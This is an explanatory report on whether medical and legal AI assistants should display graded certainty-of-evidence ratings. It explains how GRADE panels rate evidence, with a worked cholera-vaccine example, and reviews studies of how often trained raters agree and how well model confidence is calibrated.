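# Should AI assistants in medicine and law adopt graded certainty-of-evidence frameworks?

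## What a certainty grade measures and what it leaves out

A certainty-of-evidence framework is a fixed scale, with written rules, that experts use to record how much support a conclusion has. The most widely used one in clinical medicine is GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation). Reviewers using GRADE rate the certainty of the research behind a claim as high, moderate, low or very low and give their reasons. Some forensic scientists report a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable a finding is under one account of events than under a rival account, and some lawyers use stock phrases to tell a client how likely a position is to succeed. AI assistants built on language models mostly answer medical and legal questions in plain prose, with no such scale.

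Suppose a family doctor asks an assistant whether a cannabis-based mouth spray helps patients with chronic nerve pain. The assistant replies that such sprays reduce nerve pain and improve sleep, and adds a sentence about dizziness. A lawyer asks another assistant whether a landlord who has accepted late rent for a year can still evict the tenant for paying late. It replies that repeated acceptance waives the right, unless the lease has a clause to the contrary. But the doctor cannot tell from the reply whether the claim rests on ten large trials or two small ones, and the lawyer cannot tell whether the rule comes from the state's highest court or from a passing remark by one trial judge.

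### Support, faithfulness and correctness

"Confidence" in an AI assistant's answer can refer to three different questions. The first is how strong the evidence is or, in law, the authority. That depends on the research literature or the case law, not on the assistant. The second is whether the answer represents that evidence faithfully, which can be checked by comparing the answer with its sources. The third is how likely the answer is to be correct. This is a prediction, which can draw on the evidence but also on how hard the question is and how often the model has answered similar questions correctly.

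If the trials of the mouth spray are few and small, an assistant that answers "the spray may reduce pain, but the evidence is of low certainty" has reported weak support faithfully, and the report itself could be almost certainly right. *Efficacy and Safety of Cannabis Derivates and Their Synthetic Analogs* gives GRADE's wording for each level, in which a treatment "reduces" a risk at high certainty, "probably reduces" it at moderate and "may reduce" it at low, while at very low certainty the effects are "very uncertain". An assistant that answers "large trials show that the spray reduces pain" and cites a report on twelve patients has misstated the evidence, even if the spray does reduce pain. A legal assistant makes the same mistake when it cites a real supreme court judgment for a rule that the judgment does not contain.

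A false claim can also have strong evidence behind it. For *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*, Tayebi Arasteh (2026) assembled a large set of clinical claims that includes 395 medical reversals, which are once-standard practices that a randomized trial later overturned. Each is labeled "false" but has the grade it appeared to deserve before the reversal, which was usually high. A careful summary written the year before one of those trials would have accurately reported strong evidence for a false claim. The set has only seven true claims with weak support, since most weakly studied claims are labeled "truth-uncertain" instead.

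A single probability can't replace a certainty grade, because it doesn't show how far new evidence should move it. *Same Answer, Different Future* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares one head in two coin tosses with twenty heads in forty. An observer who started with no view about the coin would put the chance of heads on the next toss at 50% in both cases. If that toss comes up heads, the observer who had seen two tosses moves to 60%, while the observer who had seen forty moves only to about 51%. The paper distinguishes the *content* of a belief (what it predicts now) from its *weight* (how many new observations it is worth). A certainty grade is closer to weight, although it also takes in flaws in the studies as well as their size.

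Language models may not track the weight of evidence very well either. Li and colleagues tested nine openly available models and found that they gave the same 64 tosses the weight of 20 to 53 observations when shown the full sequence, and of 9 to 151 when shown only the totals.

### What a guideline panel rates

In GRADE, certainty applies to an estimate of an effect. Suppose trials suggest that a drug prevents 10 strokes for every 1,000 people who take it. In the definitions that *Methods for trustworthy nutritional recommendations NutriRECS* reproduces, high certainty means that the panel is very confident the true figure is close to 10. Moderate certainty means the true figure is probably close to 10 but could be substantially different. At low certainty it may well be 3 or 20, and at very low certainty it is likely to be far from 10. The paper acknowledges that certainty is a continuum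 and that dividing it into four levels is somewhat arbitrary, but argues that simplicity and transparency justify the division.

Panels rate certainty separately for each outcome, and *Guidance to best tools and practices for systematic reviews* includes this in its definition. The evidence on a drug might be rated high certainty for strokes but low certainty for falls, if the trials recorded falls badly. If an answer about "the drug" comes with only a single letter or word as its grade, readers can't tell which outcome the grade refers to.

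Strength of recommendation is a separate rating. *Hypertension Pharmacological Treatment in Adults*, the summary of a World Health Organization guideline, defines it as the panel's confidence that the desirable effects of following the advice outweigh the undesirable ones. Suppose the drug that prevents 10 strokes per 1,000 people also causes 8 serious bleeds, and the panel has high certainty about both numbers. The panel may still recommend the drug only conditionally, because sensible patients will weigh a stroke against a bleed differently. According to *Nature of the evidence base and approaches to guide nutrition interventions*, a strong recommendation indicates that most patients should receive the treatment.

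*Strong recommendations from low certainty evidence*, an analysis of national guidelines, notes that panels are more likely to issue strong recommendations when the certainty of evidence is high, but it focuses on cases where they issue them when certainty is low. An assistant that changes "strongly recommended" to "strongly supported by evidence" therefore misreports its source, and few readers would notice.

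### Scoring a model's confidence

Model confidence is the probability that a model's answer is correct, as implied by its output or by some signal inside the model. The simplest way to get it is to ask the model. The prompt in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) shows the model its earlier answer and offers ten phrases, each tied to a probability range, from "No chance" (0 to 10%) to "Almost certain" (90 to 100%). If a model answers that the starting dose is 5 mg and picks "Highly likely", it is giving that answer an 80 to 90% chance of being right. It could also pick "Almost certain" for the answer "the evidence on this is very weak", and it might be right to do so.

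The confidence figure should also depend on the evidence available to the model. Li, Shung and Stadie (2026) argue in *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way* that confidence should match the chance of a correct answer given that evidence, and change whenever new evidence changes that chance. They observe that models tend to answer even when the evidence is insufficient.

A model is calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right. If it gives 100 answers at 80% confidence and 80 are right, it is calibrated at that level. If only 60 are right, it is overconfident by 20 points. Researchers often average these gaps across confidence levels. For example, a model that gets 40 of 50 answers right at 90% confidence and 30 of 50 right at 60% is off by 10 points on the first group and 0 on the second, for an average error of 5 points. *Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy* (Ye,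 Dineen and colleagues, 2025), a survey of how researchers test medical models, warns that this average can change with how the answers are grouped.

Discrimination is the ability to separate claims that hold up from claims that do not. The usual measure is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Some studies report a C-index, which is interpreted in much the same way. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1.0 is perfect. For example, if two right answers have confidences of 90% and 60% and two wrong ones have 70% and 40%, the right answer has the higher confidence in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75.

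*Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026) gives a good figure, 0.876, for a model making forced choices on medical problems. The model's confidence fell when information was missing, but it did not respond properly to conflicting evidence. Conflict between studies is a standard reason for a GRADE panel to lower its rating.

A model can be well calibrated without its confidence separating right answers from wrong ones, or the reverse. If it attaches 80% to every answer and is right 80% of the time, its calibration is perfect, but its confidence doesn't help readers pick out the wrong answers. If it gives 99% to every right answer and 95% to every wrong one, it separates them perfectly, but readers will trust the wrong ones far too much. When the grades are words, one can check straight away whether "high" claims hold up more often than "low" ones, but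 can't check the calibration of "high" until someone attaches a number to it.

Kappa measures whether two raters agree more than they would by chance. In a hypothetical example, two reviewers each grade the same 100 bodies of evidence, each consisting of all the studies on one question and one outcome. The table merges the four grades into two to keep it small.

| | Reviewer B: high or moderate | Reviewer B: low or very low | Total |
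|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A: high or moderate | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Reviewer A: low or very low | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

They agree on 40 + 30 = 70 cases, or 0.70. Some of that is luck. If both had handed out the same numbers of grades at random, they would have agreed on "high or moderate" in 0.50 × 0.60 = 0.30 of cases and on "low or very low" in 0.50 × 0.40 = 0.20, which makes 0.50 in all. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance divided by the most there could have been:

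(0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.40

Kappa can be low even when reviewers agree often, if nearly every case gets the same grade. If two reviewers both choose the lower category for 89 of 100 cases, both choose the upper for 1, and disagree on the other 10, five in each direction, they agree 90% of the time. But kappa is only about 0.11, because they would be expected to agree about 89% of the time by chance. Ye and colleagues list this among the known problems with kappa. High agreement also doesn't show that the grades are correct, since two reviewers can make the same mistake.

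### How assistants answer, and who asks them

A language model is a program that has learned from an enormous amount of text to predict what comes next, and it writes an answer by repeating that prediction. Professional products usually add a search step, called retrieval-augmented generation. The software searches a collection of papers, guidelines or judgments for passages that match the question and passes them to the model along with the question. The model then writes an answer that cites them. *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*, a systematic review, describes OpenEvidence, a popular American medical assistant, as working this way. Martyniuk and McNeil (2026) explain in *OpenEvidence* that the user can type a question in ordinary language, including patient details, and get an answer with references.

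References help, but they don't settle any of the three questions. The search can return outdated or conflicting papers. The model can also misread good ones. Ye and colleagues cite automated audits in which medical models often referred to papers that were only loosely relevant or did not fully support the claim. And a reference directs the reader to a study without showing how good it is. OpenEvidence makes this last complaint about AI summaries in general, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenEvidence launches medical AI copilot feature that grades medical evidence*. The company was launching a remedy, so it had a reason to stress the problem, but the problem seems real.

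Many clinicians now rely on such answers. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence*, 72% of US physicians said they use at least one AI application in their practice. The most common use was summarizing research and standards of care, at 39%, up from 13% in 2024. An October 2026 study in *JAMA* examined usage records instead of survey replies. According to Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*, the study found that OpenEvidence grew from 355 monthly users in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026, and that about 52% of queries concerned clinical decisions.

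Nonalgorithmic's *When the answer will be there* (2026), an essay on the study, points out that three of the study's authors work for OpenEvidence and that the study measured use but not whether the answers were right. The essay also highlights what may be the most relevant finding here, that clinicians often asked about matters outside their own field. These questions made up 35% of the total in one specialty and as much as 88% in another. A cardiologist can often recognize from memory that a sentence about heart drugs is overconfident, but probably can't do the same for one about skin disease.

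Surveys of lawyers report different levels of AI use but agree that it is rising. The State Bar of Texas' *Texas attorneys' AI use more than doubled since 2024* (2026) puts use at 62%, up from 30% two years earlier, with legal research the most common purpose. Bloomberg Law's *83% of Lawyers Use AI But Efficiency Gains Lag* (2026) reports 83% among about 700 respondents, and LexisNexis' *Scaling up* reports 94% among 543 legal professionals in the UK. LexisNexis sells legal AI, and lawyers interested in AI are presumably more likely to answer a survey about it, so the State Bar's lower figure looks the safest.

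Among Texas attorneys who use AI, 63% use ChatGPT, a general chatbot, and 30% use the most popular specialist legal product. The legal technology company 8am (2026) found a similar gap in its survey, with 69% of legal professionals using general-purpose tools for work and 42% using legal ones. Much legal research may therefore involve no search of a curated legal collection.

### What adoption would mean

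"Should AI assistants adopt graded certainty?" is too vague to answer without specifying what is graded, who assigns the grade and who reads it. A grade can describe the certainty of the evidence, the strength of a recommendation, the standing of a legal authority or the model's confidence in its own answer. A published grade is one that human reviewers have assigned and the assistant passes on, whereas a generated grade is one that the assistant works out when it answers. A guideline author, a patient and a judge may interpret the same word differently.

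The way to check a grade depends on whether it was published or generated. One can check a published grade by opening the source and confirming that the panel gave that rating for that treatment and that outcome. One can compare a generated grade with the grades of trained reviewers, using kappa to measure agreement, or wait to see which claims survive later research or litigation. Waiting tests discrimination and, if the grades have numbers attached, calibration.

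An assistant might show an emergency doctor a certainty grade of "low" that a guideline panel published last year for the exact treatment in question. Or it might show a patient a "low" that it produced a few seconds ago, on a topic where nobody has compared its grades with a panel's. The two would look identical on the screen, but one could reasonably want assistants to show the panel's grades and not their own untested ones.

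## How clinical guideline panels grade a body of evidence

A panel reaches a rating such as "low" certainty through a series of separate judgments, each with its own rules. More than 100 organizations, including the World Health Organization (WHO), have adopted the GRADE framework, according to a 2026 editorial in the *United European Gastroenterology Journal*. The work usually starts with a systematic review, in which researchers search for every study on a question and, where they can, pool the results into one estimate. The reviewers grade the certainty of that estimate. In a separate step, a guideline panel, often made up of different people, decides what to recommend.

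### From the question to a starting grade

Reviewers begin by making the question specific. *Core GRADE 1* (Guyatt, Agoritsas and colleagues, 2025) defines a question by its population, intervention, comparison and outcome. "Do cholera vaccines work?" becomes something like "Among people living where cholera is common, do two doses of the vaccine Shanchol, compared with placebo, reduce confirmed cases over two years?" The grade applies to the question at that level of detail, so reviewers have to grade again if the number of doses or the length of follow-up changes.

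Guideline panels then choose the outcomes, ideally before anyone has seen the results. They prefer outcomes that patients care about, such as strokes, over laboratory measurements. Cochrane, an international network that produces systematic reviews, allows at most seven outcomes in a review's summary table.

The starting grade depends on the type of study. *Core GRADE 2* (Guyatt, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) starts randomized trials at high certainty and observational studies, which don't assign treatment at random, at low. People who choose to take a cholera vaccine may also be more likely to boil their water, and statistical adjustment can't fully remove the effect of such differences. Wider GRADE guidance now lets reviewers start observational studies at high if they assess them with ROBINS-I, a detailed tool that compares each study with an ideal trial. Reviewers then usually take off two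 levels because the groups were not comparable, so most of these studies still end up at low.

### Reasons to lower the grade

Reviewers lower the rating by one level for a serious problem and by two for a very serious one. Cochrane's guidance lists five kinds of problem: risk of bias, inconsistency, indirectness, imprecision and publication bias.

Risk of bias means flaws in how researchers ran the studies, such as letting patients know which treatment they were getting or losing track of many of them. Reviewers need the full report of each trial, and preferably its protocol, to judge this risk. BMJ Best Practice's *What is GRADE?* stresses that the rating applies to the whole body of evidence for an outcome, not to each study. Patients who know their treatment may report less pain, but knowing is very unlikely to affect whether they survive, so reviewers can lower the certainty rating by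 one level for pain but not for deaths, even when the evidence comes from the same trials.

Inconsistency means that the studies disagree and nobody can explain why. To judge this, reviewers need each study's own result as well as the pooled one. They often use I², the percentage of the variation between studies that goes beyond what chance would produce. If there is a good explanation for the disagreement, such as a drug working in adults but not in infants, reviewers can grade two estimates separately instead of lowering the grade of one.

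Indirectness is a mismatch between the studies and the question. *Cholera Vaccine (2022)*, a US advisory committee's recommendations, includes an example. The committee rated the evidence that one oral vaccine protects children as moderate because researchers had inferred protection from the children's immune responses instead of counting cases of cholera. It rated the evidence on safety in children as low because few children had been studied (468 received the vaccine and 75 a placebo).

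The second problem, imprecision, needs the most input. Reviewers look at the 95% confidence interval, the range in which the true effect plausibly lies. To judge whether the interval is too wide, they must first choose a threshold. *Core GRADE 2* offers two options, either no effect or the minimal important difference, which is the smallest effect that patients would consider important.

The paper illustrates this with trials of corticosteroids for pneumonia, which found 29 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients, with an interval from 52 fewer to 6 fewer. If the question is whether the drugs save any lives, the whole interval shows a benefit and the reviewers don't lower the grade. If they decide that a benefit below 10 deaths per 1,000 would be unimportant, the interval includes unimportant benefits and they lower the grade by one level. If they set the threshold at 5, they don't lower it. The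 grade for the same data therefore depends on a value judgment about how many deaths matter, and Guyatt and colleagues want that judgment to reflect the values of patients.

Panels usually lower the certainty rating by two levels when the confidence interval includes both an important benefit and an important harm. In the paper's example, the estimated effect of a lower dose of corticosteroids for vasculitis (inflamed blood vessels) was 21 fewer deaths per 1,000, but the interval ran from 60 fewer to 36 more. The paper also suggests asking whether it is more appropriate to say that the lower dose "likely" reduces deaths or that it "may". This is slightly circular, since the wording is supposed to follow from the grade.

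Reviewers need absolute effects to make these judgments. A treatment that halves a risk might cut it from 2% to 1% or from 40% to 20%, and only the second reduction may be worth the side effects. Someone who has only the relative figure from an abstract can't tell whether the effect meets the threshold.

Even an interval that clears the threshold may not be enough. Small early trials sometimes find huge effects that later trials fail to repeat. When the relative reduction is above roughly 30 to 40%, reviewers therefore compare the total number of patients with the number that a single well-planned trial would need. Suppose 10% of untreated patients have a heart attack, and the planners want to detect a fall of a quarter, to 7.5%. With the usual error rates (a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 20% chance of missing a real effect), the standard formula gives, for each group:

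(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.075 × 0.925) / (0.10 − 0.075)² ≈ 2,000

If all the trials together have fewer than about 4,000 patients, the evidence loses a level, however impressive the result.

Publication bias arises when studies with disappointing results go unpublished. The evidence for it is mostly circumstantial, so reviewers look at trial registries and funding. Guyatt, Wang and colleagues (2025) say in *Core GRADE 4* that a set of small, industry-funded studies should raise suspicion.

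Reviewers can weigh the five judgments together rather than simply adding them up. Clarity Research's *Core GRADE*, a page of questions and answers on the method, allows reviewers with mild doubts about both bias and missing studies to combine them and lower the grade by one level, even if neither doubt would justify it alone. This seems sensible, but it means two careful reviewers could reach different grades.

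### Reasons to raise the grade

Reviewers can also raise observational evidence from low, most commonly because the effect is large. By convention, they may add one level if a treatment at least halves or doubles a risk, and two if it changes the risk fivefold, because differences between the groups are less likely to explain an effect that large. *Core GRADE 4* reserves this upgrade for well-conducted studies.

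A dose-response pattern is another reason to raise the grade. If heavier smokers get more lung cancer than lighter smokers, smoking is a more plausible cause. Reviewers may also raise the grade when the likely bias makes the effect look smaller than it is. If doctors give a drug mainly to their sickest patients and those patients still live longer than untreated patients, the true benefit is probably larger than the study suggests.

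### A worked example: oral cholera vaccines

The Cochrane review *Oral killed cholera vaccines for preventing cholera* (Saif-Ur-Rahman, Mamun and colleagues, 2024) analyzed five randomized trials with 462,754 participants. Two reviewers graded the evidence independently. The table gives the results for two vaccines as risk ratios with 95% confidence intervals. A risk ratio of 0.63 means vaccinated people had 37% fewer cases.

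| Vaccine and follow-up | First trial | Second trial | Pooled | I² | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shanchol, 1 year | Kolkata: 0.55 (0.34 to 0.88) | Dhaka: 0.69 (0.48 to 1.00) | 0.63 (0.47 to 0.85) | 0% | High |
| Shanchol, 2 years | Kolkata: 0.24 (0.19 to 0.30) | Dhaka: 0.55 (0.41 to 0.74) | 0.36 (0.16 to 0.81) | 95% | Moderate |
| Shanchol, 5 years | Kolkata: 0.20 (0.15 to 0.26) | None | 0.20 (0.15 to 0.26) | n/a | High |
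| Dukoral, 5 months or 2 years | Military volunteers: 0.14 (0.10 to 0.19) | General population: 0.39 (0.31 to 0.51) | 0.24 (0.08 to 0.65) | 96% | High |

Two doses of Shanchol appear to protect better at two years than at one, but the two-year evidence has a lower grade. The grade reflects how well the studies establish the size of an effect, whether it is large or small. The two trials roughly agree at one year. At two years, Kolkata had 76% fewer cases and Dhaka had 45% fewer, and the confidence intervals don't overlap. The pooled figure of 64% therefore doesn't match the result in either city. The reviewers lowered the grade by one level for this unexplained inconsistency.

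In a footnote, the reviewers attribute the uncertainty to "differences in the magnitude of the effect estimate". Both trials found clear protection, and only the size of the effect differed. If the reviewers had asked whether the vaccine has any effect at two years, they could arguably have left the grade at high. But in their conclusion they apply "moderate" to the claim that the vaccine is better than placebo. They also write that two doses "reduces" cases at one year and at two, although GRADE's usual wording for moderate certainty is "likely" or "probably" reduces. An AI assistant that quoted the sentence without the grade would hide the difference in certainty.

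Other reviewers might have decided differently. The Dhaka trial had no placebo, and people moved between vaccinated and unvaccinated areas, which would tend to shrink the measured effect. That could explain some of the inconsistency. The upper end of the two-year interval is also five times the lower end. *Core GRADE 2*, which appeared after the review, treats a ratio of three or more around a large effect as a reason to consider taking off two levels for imprecision. But the width here comes mostly from the disagreement between the trials, so deducting for both inconsistency and imprecision would count the same problem twice.

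The Dukoral row is harder to defend. Its trial results are just as inconsistent, but the reviewers kept the grade at high without explaining why they accepted the inconsistency. They mention limitations in the studies that "did not impact the outcome". One trial followed military volunteers for five months, and the other followed a general population for two years. These differences may explain the gap in results, but they also raise doubts about pooling the trials.

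There also seems to be a problem with the Cochrane review's figures for the Kolkata trial. *Oral Cholera Vaccine Efficacy and Effectiveness*, a separate review, reports that the trial recorded 20 cases among vaccinated people and 68 in the placebo group over two years, a 67% reduction. The Cochrane review gives 76%, with an interval that looks far too narrow for 88 cases. A rough calculation from the counts gives a risk ratio of 0.32 (0.20 to 0.53), without adjusting for the trial's randomization of whole dwellings. Using that result instead of the Cochrane figure would reduce I² from 95% to about 70% and weaken the case for lowering the grade. The Cochrane reviewers may have used different data, but their Kolkata figures also show protection rising from 45% at one year to 80% at five, which would be odd for a vaccine. An assistant that accurately reported the published grade could therefore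 be repeating a mistake.

The threshold matters because the same counts amount to about 1.3 fewer cases per 1,000 people over two years. The review's summary tables list only relative effects, although the reviewers acknowledge that the absolute reduction is small. They suggest that the impact could be larger in places with fewer outbreaks or where cholera is not endemic.

The manufacturer of Shanchol decided to stop making it by the end of 2023. The review found no eligible trials of the similar vaccines Euvichol and Euvichol-Plus. The reviewers consider it reasonable to apply the Shanchol results to them because the vaccines produce comparable immune responses. They are probably right, but a panel asked about Euvichol-Plus would still have to consider lowering the grade for indirectness. If an assistant copied "high" from the Shanchol table into an answer about Euvichol-Plus, it would be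 showing a grade that no reviewer had assigned to that vaccine.

### From certainty to a recommendation

*Methods for the Development of Healthcare Practice Recommendations Using Systematic Reviews* (Platz, 2021) states that evidence "is in itself not a recommendation". A systematic review often covers one treatment, while a doctor has to choose among several. Platz lists four considerations that GRADE panels must weigh: the balance of good and bad consequences, the certainty of the evidence, the values of the people affected, and the resources required. A panel normally gives the evidence as a whole the lowest certainty grade among the outcomes it considers critical.

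Under *Core GRADE 7*, a recommendation is strong only if the balance of consequences is clear, so two panels can accept the same evidence but disagree about what to do. For example, high-certainty evidence that a cholera vaccine works might support a strong recommendation for a refugee camp but no recommendation for a city with clean water.

The reverse also happens, and panels sometimes recommend an action strongly on low-certainty evidence. GRADE guidance permits this in five situations:

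- The condition is life-threatening, and the treatment may help.
- The benefit is uncertain but the harm is not, which justifies a strong recommendation against the treatment.
- Two options seem equally good, but one is clearly safer or cheaper.
- Two options are known to be equally good, and one may be riskier or more expensive.
- The treatment might cause a catastrophe.

Strong recommendations based on low-certainty evidence are meant to be exceptions, but they seem common in practice. In *World Health Organization recommendations are often strong based on low confidence in effect estimates* (2014), Alexander and colleagues examined 456 recommendations from 43 WHO guidelines. Of the 289 strong recommendations, 160 (55%) rested on evidence of low or very low certainty. In a 2016 follow-up, the researchers judged that only 25 of the 160 fitted one of the five situations that justify a strong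 recommendation on such evidence, and that 73 should have been conditional. They judged that the rest were either good practice statements, meaning advice too obvious to test, or had better evidence behind them than the panel's grade implied.

The problem extends beyond the WHO. Yao and colleagues (2021) studied American heart and cancer guidelines in *Discordant and inappropriate discordant recommendations in consensus and evidence based guidelines* and found that panels relying on expert consensus made such recommendations more often than panels working from systematic reviews.

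Critics conclude that many panels decide what they want to recommend and then treat the grade as a formality. Interviews by Alexander's group partly support this view, since some WHO panel members worried that governments would ignore conditional advice. Defenders reply that certainty is only one of several considerations. *Moving toward the Development and Effective Implementation of High-Quality Guidelines*, a review of guideline methods in pediatric surgery, counts it as a strength of GRADE that a panel can make a strong recommendation on weaker evidence if it does so transparently. The defenders are right about the principle, but in the 2016 count, nearly half of the WHO's strong recommendations on weaker evidence lacked adequate justification. An assistant that displays the strength of a recommendation therefore also needs to display the certainty of the evidence.

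### Task Force letters and Oxford levels

Some systems combine ratings that GRADE keeps separate. The US Preventive Services Task Force, which advises on screening and other preventive care, uses a single letter grade for both its certainty and the size of the net benefit (benefits minus harms).

| Certainty | Substantial benefit | Moderate benefit | Small benefit | No benefit or net harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
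| High | A | B | C | D |
| Moderate | B | B | C | D |
| Low | I | I | I | I |

The Task Force's letter grades are convenient because A through D each correspond to an action: doctors should offer a service graded A or B, offer it selectively if it's graded C, and discourage it if it's graded D. An "I" means that the evidence is insufficient. But readers can't tell from the letter alone how certain the Task Force is. A "B" may mean high certainty of a moderate benefit or moderate certainty of a substantial one. A "C" may look like a sign of weak evidence even when the Task Force is highly certain that the benefit is small.

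The levels of the Oxford Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine mainly rank types of study. For treatments, a systematic review of randomized trials is at level 1 and reasoning from biological mechanisms is at level 5. Users may lower a level for problems such as inconsistency, but according to the review of pediatric surgery guidelines, GRADE has more explicit criteria for this and grades each outcome across studies. A doctor can assign an Oxford level in seconds, but the one-year and two-year results for Shanchol would both start at level 1.

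Letter grades also mean different things in different systems. A "B" from the Task Force is a recommendation to offer a service, whereas a "B" from Käypä hoito, a Finnish guideline service, describes the evidence. Käypä hoito (2024) summarizes the Cochrane cholera review under a single "Level of evidence: B", although the review grades eight results separately, seven as high and one as moderate.

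### What Core GRADE simplified

By 2025 the instructions for GRADE were spread over two decades of papers. Guyatt, Hultcrantz and colleagues (2025), in *Why Core GRADE is needed*, describe these instructions as out of date and poorly organized. They responded with Core GRADE, a series of seven papers in the *BMJ* that uses flowcharts to guide users through the main judgments in comparing one treatment with one alternative.

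The most useful simplification is probably in the thresholds. Fuller versions of GRADE also let reviewers judge whether an effect is small, moderate or large, which requires extra thresholds. *Core GRADE 2* leaves these out of the standard procedure because users found them difficult and the authors saw little gain. It also ties the wording of a conclusion to the chosen threshold. At moderate certainty, a treatment "likely has a benefit" if the threshold is no effect, and "likely has an important benefit" if it is the minimal important difference. The simpler method still depends on judgment. *The GRADE System for Rating Clinical Guidelines* (Kavanagh, 2009) raised a more basic objection to GRADE, that nobody had shown the system itself to be reliable.

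Core GRADE has no formal endorsement from the GRADE Working Group, the international body that maintains the method. On its own *What is GRADE?* page, the working group discourages "modified GRADE approaches". It has also produced a new manual, the GRADE Book, which is due to fully replace the old handbook by the end of 2026. A Cochrane (2025) methods group describes the book as the official source and says that it makes major changes based on decision thresholds. According to *GRADE Certainty Ratings* (2025), the working group has also simplified its terminology by dropping a system of labels for different kinds of threshold, which had confused users. It now refers simply to the threshold or range that the reviewers chose.

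GRADE therefore has two current rulebooks, and the threshold is central to both. A company that advertises GRADE ratings in its AI assistant would need to state which rulebook the software follows and which threshold each grade refers to. Otherwise, a "moderate" rating from the software could mean something different from a "moderate" rating from a panel.

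## Whether trained raters agree and whether grades predict later results

GRADE leaves so much to judgment that two careful reviewers can follow its rules and reach different grades. Researchers have tested how often this happens, and whether results with high grades hold up better than others when new trials come out. Both questions matter for AI assistants that show grades, because a doctor who reads "low" needs to know whether another panel would have chosen "moderate" and how likely the finding is to change.

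### How often raters agree

Hartling, Fernandes and colleagues (2012), in *From the Trenches*, had pairs of reviewers independently grade the evidence in three systematic reviews from their own research center. The four reviewers had from four to more than ten years of experience with systematic reviews, and all had read the GRADE guidance. The table shows kappa where the researchers reported it, and otherwise the percentage of cases in which the pair agreed.

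| | Bronchiolitis (51 assessments) | Rotator cuff tears (24) | Hip fracture pain (36) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of bias | 0.41 | 33% | 0.06 |
| Consistency | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.79 |
| Directness | 41% | 100% | 100% |
| Precision | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| Overall grade | 0.44 | 58% | 0.18 |

The 58% agreement is less impressive than it looks because one of the two reviewers gave the same overall grade to all 24 bodies of evidence. When one rater's grades never vary, the agreement expected by chance equals the agreement observed, so kappa is zero. The researchers therefore reported a percentage.

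Precision was the only domain in which agreement was poor every time. Some outcomes had no accepted threshold for an important effect. Where nobody had pooled the trials, the reviewers had no single confidence interval to examine, so they used minimum numbers of patients or events instead. They were also unsure how to judge a narrow interval around no effect.

Some reviewers disagreed for a more basic reason. They thought that even one study justified a "low" rating, and they reserved "very low" for outcomes with no evidence. A written rule can correct that misunderstanding, but it can't settle how large a benefit must be to matter to patients.

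*The GRADE approach is reproducible in assessing the quality of evidence* (2013) reports much better agreement. Ten students of research methods and 15 members of the GRADE Working Group completed two training exercises and then rated 16 outcomes, first by overall impression and then with GRADE. On a scale where 1 is perfect, reliability rose from 0.31 to 0.66 among the students and from 0.27 to 0.72 among the members. The members agreed no better than the students when rating by overall impression, so expertise alone doesn't seem to produce agreement. But the raters always used GRADE second, so part of the gain may have come from spending longer with the evidence.

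The headline figures also seem to describe something other than agreement between two individuals. The study gives higher figures for three raters (0.80 for students and 0.74 for members) and for four (0.84 and 0.79). This is what happens when researchers measure the reliability of an average, because averaging cancels out some of each person's error. If agreement between single raters is r, the standard formula for the reliability of an average of k raters is:

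k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With r = 0.49, this conversion gives 0.66 for two raters, 0.74 for three and 0.79 for four. With r = 0.56, it gives 0.72, 0.79 and 0.84. These nearly match the published numbers, except that the results for three and four raters appear to be swapped between the groups. If this reading is right, agreement between one rater and another was about 0.5, not 0.7. The same conversion would put the intuitive ratings below 0.2, so GRADE still improved agreement a great deal.

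A randomized comparison found lower agreement. In *CHIMERAS showed better inter-rater reliability and inter-consensus reliability than GRADE*, Wu, Chung and colleagues trained one group of raters to use GRADE and another to use CHIMERAS, a rival system the researchers had developed. Both groups rated the same 100 Cochrane reviews. The intraclass correlation between individual raters was 0.38 with GRADE and 0.54 with CHIMERAS. This statistic measures how much of the variation in ratings reflects real differences between the reviews.

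The two groups also rated the reviews very differently. With GRADE, raters judged 77% of the reviews to have low or very low certainty and 11% to have high certainty. With CHIMERAS, they put 10% in the lowest categories and 54% in the highest. CHIMERAS may be more repeatable, but we can't tell from that which group was right.

Newer studies report similar agreement for GRADE. In *Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development, and Evaluation and Confidence in Network Meta-Analysis*, Minozzi, Cinquini and colleagues (2025) asked 13 assessors to grade network meta-analyses, which compare many treatments at once, including pairs that no trial has compared directly. Agreement ranged from 0.49 to 0.70 on a statistic that is less affected than kappa when most grades fall in the same category. In *Concerns of Using Large Language Models in Health Care Research and Practice*, a review of reviews,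 the kappas between one reviewer's GRADE ratings and those of three colleagues were 0.50, 0.75 and 1.00.

The statistics differ too much for a precise ranking, but most figures for individual raters fall between about 0.4 and 0.7. A second trained reviewer might therefore score no higher than an AI assistant when both are compared with one reviewer's grades.

Part of the disagreement comes from the scale itself. In *The Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation Reliability Study*, a 2012 conference abstract that preceded the 2013 results, Mustafa, Santesso and colleagues noted that close calls are hard to fit into four categories. If two reviewers both think the evidence lies near the border between moderate and low, one may grade it moderate and the other low, even though they hold almost the same opinion.

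### Training, pairing and written rules

None of these studies compared trained GRADE users with untrained ones, so the effect of training alone is uncertain. The 13 assessors in the 2025 study had all taken a course on network meta-analysis, but fewer than half had used GRADE before. In *An exploratory descriptive survey on the use of GRADE and CINeMA* (Battain, Lamiani and colleagues, 2026), the assessors said they wanted more training and found imprecision especially hard because they had to judge it against a minimal important difference. Imprecision was also the weak point for Hartling's much more experienced reviewers, and more training probably won't remove the difficulty.

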